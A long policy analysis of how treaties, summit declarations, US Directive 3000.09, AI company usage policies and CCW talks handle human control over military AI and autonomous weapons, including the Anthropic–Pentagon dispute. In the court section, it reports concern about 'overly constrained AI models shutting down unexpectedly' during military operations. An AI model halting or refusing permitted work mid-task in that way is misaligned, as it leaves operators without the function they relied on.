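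NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The allies promised that people would exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Governability, which is more specific, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and can disengage or switch off a system that shows it. A crew that can recall its munition by radio but gets no pictures from it would be able to disengage it but not to detect unintended behaviour.

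The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it later that year. By November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and more joined later. Endorsing states agree that armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and should train the people who use it or approve its use to make informed judgements and guard against automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, so these measures apply to officers working from target lists as well as to weapon crews.

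France promoted a declaration on human control at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its main pledge, according to France's UN submission *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, is that supporters will not authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-and-death decision while it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

It is hard to think of a weapon that any organised army would have to give up because of this promise, although it sounds like the firmest of the seven. The promise covers only weapons that operate "completely" outside a chain of command. A loitering munition falls within one because a commander orders its launch, and so does a mine on a road because an officer ordered it laid. The EU's condition for its defence fund is much stricter, because it requires that meaningful human control over selecting and attacking people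 be possible.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The remaining three texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies and researchers attend alongside governments. Because each summit covered the same subject, the texts show how far governments were willing to go on human control from one year to the next.

The first summit took place in The Hague in February 2023. In the resulting Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), states promised to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. It also stressed human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Those limitations can leave a person present but too rushed to oversee anything, like an officer who has ten seconds for each building. But the Call to Action gives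 no advice on this problem and doesn't mention control over the use of force. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* quoted critics who said that the Call to Action failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

Governments went further in Seoul in September 2024. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), known as the Blueprint for Action, calls for appropriate human involvement, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". It also singles out AI-enabled weapons and combat decision-support systems for particular attention.

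The Seoul wording is still looser than it first appears, because a measure can relate to human judgement without ensuring that anyone exercises it. A form on which the officer ticks "reviewed" would qualify. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the next summit, later described the Blueprint as outlining principles to ensure "meaningful human control", a phrase the Blueprint does not use. Non-binding texts can come to be seen as stronger than they are, especially by governments that want them to be stronger.

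In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, REAIM dropped the passage on control over the use of force. Its Pathways to Action instead says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the setting, the task, the technology, the risks, and human factors such as training and fatigue.

Whether this is weaker depends on the system. It is clearly weaker for the loitering munition, since the summit no longer called for control over force. The drafters may have wanted to leave weapons to the GGE, whose work they mention, but the text no longer covers the crew's case. For the officer with the target list, the new sentence is the most direct statement in any of the seven texts. An army could still dispute whether it applies, because an officer who approves 40 buildings in under seven minutes can always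 say that the software only helped.

Other parts of the A Coruña text would make that claim easier to check. It says governments should keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, test each system for defined uses, and consider naming a senior official responsible for military AI. If a log showed that an officer spent ten seconds on every building, that would be good evidence that the software had replaced the officer's judgement. The paragraph on audit trails may therefore be more useful than the one on human judgement, if armies let anyone read the logs.

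### Who stayed out, and why

| Text | On the human role | Supporters | Follow-up | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Humans keep responsibility; "human-machine interaction" | All CCW parties | Further talks in the GGE | None among the parties |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Judgement and care; ability to switch off | All NATO members, now 32 | An advisory review board | Open to members only |
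| Political Declaration, 2023 | Human chain of command; trained users | 47 by November 2023 | Meetings of endorsing states | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Responsibility and oversight | About 60 | The next summit | Russia, Israel |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Measures on judgement and control over force | 61 | The next summit | China, Russia |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | No life-and-death decision completely outside human control | 28 | No concrete measures | United States, Britain |
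| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Software supports judgement and does not replace it | 45 | No further summit fixed in February 2026 | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |

Sources differ on how many states endorsed the outcome of the REAIM summit in The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Reuters reported more than 60. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 for the Seoul summit. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45.

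The loss of China and the United States matters more than the total number of endorsements. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that both countries endorsed the first REAIM text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Governments had dropped the language on control over force by the third text, so strong wording on weapons can't explain why support fell.

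Delegates in A Coruña also said that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The list of signatories partly fits this explanation. Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing, including Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection. All eight had accepted NATO's rather similar principles, so they are unlikely to have objected to the ideas. But Finland and Norway also border Russia and did sign, so the explanation is incomplete.

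Dawn reported that some governments were also uncomfortable with the greater detail, even though the text was non-binding. Responsible use is easy to promise, but a government that has promised audit trails and a named official may have to explain itself to its parliament if it has neither.

China had said as early as 2023 that it preferred to work through the UN, according to Reuters. The American objection is broader. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign any of the three statements, as *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports, and Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" of AI. Britain complained of too little practical clarity and too little attention to national security, though it seems to have meant the summit's general statement on AI. Britain signed in A Coruña a year later. HCSS counted 26 signatories to the Paris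 declaration on weapons at the time of the Paris summit, most of them European, while France later reported 28.

Fear of falling behind probably underlies many of these decisions. In the 2023 Call to Action, governments recognised that adopting AI too slowly could put them at a military disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause inadvertent harm. A state that worries mainly about falling behind has little reason to sign a text about inadvertent harm, particularly if its main rival has not signed.

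### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI with far more support, but states promise less in them. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first in 2024. According to the United Nations, 165 states voted for it in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which finally brought software that generates target lists into a UN discussion.

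Only 31 member states submitted views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Even if all 31 had voted for the resolution, they would make up fewer than one in five of its supporters. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI. The resulting United Nations report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarises the submissions, in which states listed dangers including less time for targeting decisions and a loss of human control over the use of force. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process to deal with these dangers.

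The second resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which the organisers scheduled for June 2026. This time the United States voted against, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China was not among the ten states that opposed the resolution or abstained. (The Assembly votes separately on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the result from autumn 2026.)

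Three days of talks bind no state, so the US vote must have been about what might follow. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over AI. Klare connects this position with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. States that voted yes urged everyone to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, but did not promise to keep a person in any decision.

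### Nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The United States put nearly the same words into the first version of its Political Declaration, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced in part, but the November 2023 version omits them.

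The Seoul Blueprint repeated the clause, which made headlines, for instance in Fortune (2024). China did not sign the Blueprint, but two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

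States probably found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons because the promise requires them to give up little. No nuclear-armed state has said it wants software to order a launch, whereas navies have relied for decades on guns that fire automatically. Speed also matters less. A ship that waits for a human to approve each shot may sink, but a state with submarines at sea can still retaliate after a delay. And a nuclear launch is a single, extremely rare decision made by one or a few leaders, who don't want to give up that power. In an air campaign with hundreds of targets a day, there is no such obvious point at which a human should decide.

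The Lima understanding also covers only the leader's decision, not the work that informs it. If early-warning software reports that 200 missiles will land in 15 minutes, the president still decides whether to fire back, as the understanding requires, but the software has supplied nearly everything the decision depends on. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The older wording would cover Petrov's job because it refers to "informing" decisions.

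Governments divided once a UN text covered these surrounding systems. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against, although the first three had made a similar promise in 2022. Every other nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained, according to RSIS.

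RSIS's explanation is that nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to impose conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That seems right but incomplete, and it doesn't mean the three Western states have changed their minds about human control. They seem to prefer a promise in their own words, which they can interpret and withdraw, to a demand that refers to abolishing nuclear weapons and comes from a majority that has none.

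The A Coruña summit produced no nuclear clause. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up by the first summit, had recommended a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. The governments took up only two of its five core recommendations, and this was not one of them. Guterres made a similar but looser request in his 2025 report, asking all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. The five permanent members of the Security Council have still not made that promise together.

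### Have armed forces changed anything?

It is hard to find a public case of a defence ministry that endorsed one of these texts and then changed its weapon reviews, its training or the way its officers approve targets. Such a case would be convincing evidence that the texts have an effect. None of the seven texts sets up inspections or a complaints procedure, or requires governments to report what they have done.

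France has published more about military AI than most states. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) traces the ministry's AI strategy from 2019 to a ministry-wide instruction in January 2024 and a new agency for defence AI in May 2024. In its submission to the UN, France wrote that lawyers should review a weapon again whenever new components might significantly change its effects. It also wants operators and commanders to use their own judgment and to be able to disregard the software's output.

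All of this matches the REAIM texts, but the match is weak evidence that the texts caused it. The French strategy began four years before the first summit, and its stated aim is to speed up the use of AI in defence. France may well have influenced the summits more than the reverse. Much of the submission describes what armed forces should do, and it gives no figures on how often French lawyers repeated a review or French officers rejected a machine's proposal.

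NATO set up a review board for data and AI in 2022 to help allies put the six principles into practice, partly by developing a certification standard. None of the other texts has led to as much follow-up. But the board is only advisory, so an ally can field a system without its approval.

The American record is the most discouraging. The United States based its Political Declaration largely on policies that the Pentagon already had, including its directive on autonomy in weapons, so it had to change little to endorse it. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the school in Minab, staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven, the kind of automation bias that the United States had urged every endorsing state to train its personnel to avoid. Other endorsing states could complain, but the declaration gives them no procedure for it.

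The texts may have had effects that the public cannot see. Armed forces rarely explain where a new rule came from, and there is no public record when an officer slows down a review because of a training course. The 45 governments that endorsed the A Coruña text could resolve some of this uncertainty with little effort. Each could publish whether it has named a responsible official, how many AI systems its lawyers reviewed last year, and whether its targeting software logs the time spent on each approval. None of this would help an enemy. The text already encourages governments to share such information "where consistent with national security". The obvious occasion for comparing answers would be a fourth summit, but in February 2026 RSIS found no sign that anyone had agreed to hold one.

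## Can national directives and company rules keep a human in the decision?

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. A US programme manager who fields an autonomous weapon without the approvals the directive requires disobeys an order, whereas ignoring the Political Declaration breaks no rule. Companies that supply AI to armed forces also set limits in contracts and usage policies. None of these rules binds a state under international law, but they can bind the people who build and use the systems.

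### How a weapon gets through Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers armed systems from their design to their use in combat. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only produces target lists is presumably in the last group, so the directive does not restrict an officer who spends ten seconds approving each of 40 buildings as targets.

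Officials must then classify the weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review. A drone that follows a tank its operator marked is semi-autonomous, unless it also has an autonomous mode.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt as well. One exemption covers weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Another covers weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the field. In both cases an operator must supervise the weapon, and it may engage only objects ("materiel" targets). A ship's gun therefore goes through ordinary procurement, but a gun on a fence that fired at people would not qualify. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would include some kinds of jamming.

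All other autonomous weapons need approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development. Before the armed forces field them, the same officials must approve them again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A loitering munition that searches farmland for radars would need both approvals, and would need them again if engineers changed its algorithms or targets so much that the old approval no longer covered it.

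The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of these requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023) "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). That need is easiest to show during a war, when commanders will also most want weapons that have not been fully tested.

It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped anything. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough, or officials had granted waivers. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of target selection partly to avoid the review, in which case the directive helped keep humans in the decision even though no review took place. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

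### Why the directive is not a ban

The directive's main standard is that a weapon's design must allow its users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". For a munition that searches for targets, that judgement may consist of choosing the area and the time. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The revision didn't change that. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate.

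The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The directive also requires training for operators, a readable interface and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Diplomats at the UN are discussing these measures, among others. But the directive gives no figures, so the officials who review a weapon have to decide how large a search area is too large.

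### The directive in late 2026

The Pentagon had published no new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July for the Pentagon to update its definitions, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Much has changed around the directive, however. Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In June President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth then created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems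 (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

None of this repeals the senior review, but officials whose superiors judge them by how fast they field autonomous weapons have a reason to ask for waivers or to argue that a weapon is exempt.

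Targeting doctrine may also be changing. In June, Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, relayed a Western media report based on internal Pentagon documents. Under current rules humans initiate actions, but a revised doctrine reportedly foresees a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik has a motive to make American plans look alarming, but it also quoted a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff who confirmed the revision and attributed it to years of study. If the description is accurate, the Pentagon is preparing to move people from in the loop to on the loop, which the directive already permits.

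Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a much stronger bill, which would forbid the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it. The department would then no longer be free to decide whether to require that authorisation.

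### Britain and China

Britain's published policy is stricter in tone. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The ministry opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. But it accepts that people can be involved by setting a weapon's limits in advance, so the policy might allow a searching munition if the limits were tight. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the ministry for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes the promise difficult to check. The Pentagon has a definition and a procedure but has not promised to forgo fully autonomous weapons.

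China has told the UN talks that it favours a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it describes them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. A weapon would have to be lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A munition that its crew can recall by radio, for example, would not meet these criteria. China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what a Chinese engineer must do before a weapon enters service.

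### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military typed into the model.

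In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. His objection to surveillance was more about the law, which lawmakers did not write with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone-location records but lack the staff to turn them into a profile of every citizen, and AI could do that work. Two civil liberties groups likewise told an appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect people from such surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

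At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that week that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was more about authority and future uses than about the Pentagon's plans at the time.

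Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The Iran campaign began on 28 February, while Claude was still in use inside Maven. This use apparently did not breach Anthropic's limit on weapons, because people approved the strikes. Like the directive, then, the limit does not address hurried human approval of a machine's list. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it would not have ruled out the hypothetical classifier that searched a million foreigners' phone records for fighters.

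### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, set out the official reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

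Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because they rest on different statutes (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

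The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive doesn't matter. Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

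Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. Her reading seems more natural. Every AI company shapes its next model, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably apply the label to any supplier whose terms it found too restrictive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued along these lines on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case and complained of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

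The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would. The designation under the 2018 law stands until it does. Neither court had to decide whether a human must approve a strike, or whether Claude is reliable enough to carry one out.

The practical outcome may not depend on the courts, because Anthropic's usage policy has no effect on the Pentagon once it stops using Claude. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete.

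### What OpenAI accepted and Google dropped

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use of its systems for all lawful purposes and published part of the contract. Under the agreement, its systems may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 requires only that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement, not that they have control. Read literally, the clause therefore allows any autonomous weapon that the directive allows. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the restriction by rewriting the directive. After criticism, the company added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

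OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, behind its safeguards. This may be the more effective limit, because a model that runs only in a data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its link, though it could still choose the target before launch. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just won a deal with the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some OpenAI and Google employees took Anthropic's side in court, in a personal capacity.

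Google once had a broader rule than either company. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together. The pledge did affect Google, which let its Maven contract expire, but Palantir and others took over the work, so the military probably got the software anyway.

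### Should a supplier have a say?

Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods still think private firms should not set military policy, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, accepts that a company may refuse the government's business, but not that a company may become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

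The objection is strongest against a supplier that decides case by case. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander should not have to call a software company in the middle of an attack. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A contractual limit agreed in advance is much less of a problem, because the military can plan around it and buy another product for the excluded use. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier.

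A firm that refuses to sell its product for one purpose is also not setting policy, as long as other firms will sell theirs. If every capable supplier refused, the effect would be close to a national ban that no legislature had passed, but in 2026 the Pentagon had at least three alternatives.

Anthropic's better argument was that a supplier may refuse uses for which its product is unreliable, just as a crane maker can set a load limit without deciding what builders may build. The Pentagon's directive also requires evidence that a weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy, so the two sides were closer on weapons than their public statements suggest. They disagreed about who should judge the evidence. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and tests each version before approving it.

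Suppose a model would pick the wrong target in one strike out of 200. Anthropic might consider that unacceptable, but it would not know whether human crews on the same mission pick the wrong target in one strike out of 100. If they do, its refusal could lead to more deaths. A supplier that refuses because its model is unreliable should therefore state what error rate it would accept and what it is comparing that rate with. Otherwise its limit is a moral one. Anthropic's limit was partly moral, since it also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

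The reliability argument gives much weaker support to the limit on surveillance, because a system that tracked every American without error would be more dangerous than one that made mistakes. Anthropic was entitled to refuse to help build such a system, but engineers have no special authority on how much a government should know about its citizens, which is a matter for legislatures.

### Who can change the rules?

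| Rule | Who can change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | Superiors in the chain of command |
| Contract term | Both parties together | The supplier, if it learns of a breach |
| Company policy | The company alone | The company, through its contracts and its choice of customers |
| Act of Congress | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, and sometimes courts |

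One person, the deputy secretary at the time, signed the 2023 version of the directive. A January 2026 instruction from the Department of War (2026) governs how the department drafts, coordinates and approves such documents. That process takes longer than publishing a blog post, but the department can change the directive without a vote in Congress or agreement from a supplier or an ally, and it can waive the review for a single weapon even more easily.

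Neither side can rewrite a contract term alone, so it seems the most durable of the three non-statutory rules. But the Pentagon is a very large customer, and Hegseth changed what it demanded of a whole industry with one memo. A contract is also hard to enforce if the supplier can't see how the military uses its product. Anthropic might never have learned of a breach unless an insider had told it.

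A company policy is the easiest to change, as Google showed, although employees and customers can make a reversal embarrassing. A company can also tighten its policy quickly, and the Pentagon can do the same with the directive. A future deputy secretary could sign an order forbidding weapons that select people as targets, and it would bind the US armed forces long before any treaty did, although a successor could cancel it just as quickly.

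## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed?

After 12 years of talks, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a list of elements that an instrument might contain, but they have not agreed that the instrument will be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted a treaty by November 2026, according to Reuters. A state that joins a treaty cannot rewrite it alone, whereas one official can cancel a Pentagon directive and a company can delete its own pledge.

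According to Digital Watch, the parties first asked for an informal meeting of experts in 2013 and held it the next year. They set up the GGE in 2016, then spent years debating what the term LAWS should cover and whether the subject needed new rules. The main results were the 11 guiding principles of 2019 and a 2023 report, which added that states must not use any such weapon that cannot comply with IHL. In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. They did not specify the kind of instrument, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text.

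The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. The group discussed it and related proposals in 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to an unofficial UN transcript.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

The text follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating how armed forces use the others. It would prohibit a munition that attacks any vehicle it encounters, military or not, but would allow a ship's gun subject to regulations, for instance on how its crew can stop it.

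Agreement on this structure is limited because states disagree about which weapons to prohibit. If the ban covers only weapons that cannot comply with IHL, it forbids nothing new, and each government will conclude that its own weapons are lawful. The ICRC would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people, even any that an army could perhaps use lawfully on a front line without civilians. The regulations are similarly ambiguous, since a limit on the search area could be a new duty or just advice on how to meet an existing one.

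The draft of December 2025 mostly stayed close to existing law. The report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 stays closer still.

### Which weapons does the text cover?

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other parts that "can" identify a target, select it and attack it while no human operator steps in. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the September wording, which covers a combination "operating together" that "is capable of" doing this in a way that results in loss of life.

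"Is capable of" means much the same as "can". But just before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the phrase, according to another United Nations transcript. The description does not depend on what a system was designed to do or on its primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it depend on either.

Suppose a drone has one mode that requires an officer's approval and another that doesn't, and the army says it bought the drone for the first mode and has never used the second. The drone might escape the rules under a test of purpose, but a test of capability would make it a LAWS from the day of delivery. The capability test closes an easy loophole, but it also covers guns that navies have relied on for decades, which gives their owners a reason to keep the rules light.

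The chair also explained that a weapon is still a LAWS if people choose only a category of target in advance, such as air-defence radars, and the system picks the radar. It apparently falls outside the description if the attackers have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. The description therefore covers the searching munition but not the drone that follows a marked tank. It also seems to exclude munitions that a commander sends against a particular column of 12 trucks, although software picks which truck each one hits. That is reasonable while the column stays together, but if a bus full of refugees later joins it, the munitions pose the same problem as any weapon that searches for targets.

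The legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, sees another problem with the phrase "operating together". Under the older wording, a component probably counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch said the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. If one sensor in a network spots the target, a program elsewhere evaluates it and the nearest weapon fires, the components of the "weapon" may change from one attack to the next. Lawyers might then have to review sensors and software that nobody had thought of as weapons.

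This could bring some targeting software within the scope of the talks, if it passes targets straight to a weapon. But if an officer approves each target, a human has intervened, even if the approval takes ten seconds.

### From the December draft to the September report

Human Rights Watch and Oh Se-jin (2026), a reporter for the South Korean weekly *Hankyoreh 21*, have both listed what the GGE cut. The delegates' speeches provide some of the missing details.

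| | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | "Functionally integrated" system that "can" select and engage targets | Combination "operating together" that "is capable of" doing so with loss of life |
| Prohibitions | LAWS that cannot comply with IHL; use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited; making or transferring unlawful LAWS | LAWS that cannot comply with IHL; clauses on foreseeable effects and on manufacture gone |
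| Human role | "Human judgement and control"; regard for ethics; limits on engagements and on changes to the mission | "Control and human judgement"; ethics and both of these limits gone |
| Testing and review | States "should" test weapons and review new and modified ones | States "must" review weapons; clause on modified ones gone; anticipated effects must be understandable |
| Accountability | People stay responsible; states must investigate incidents | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

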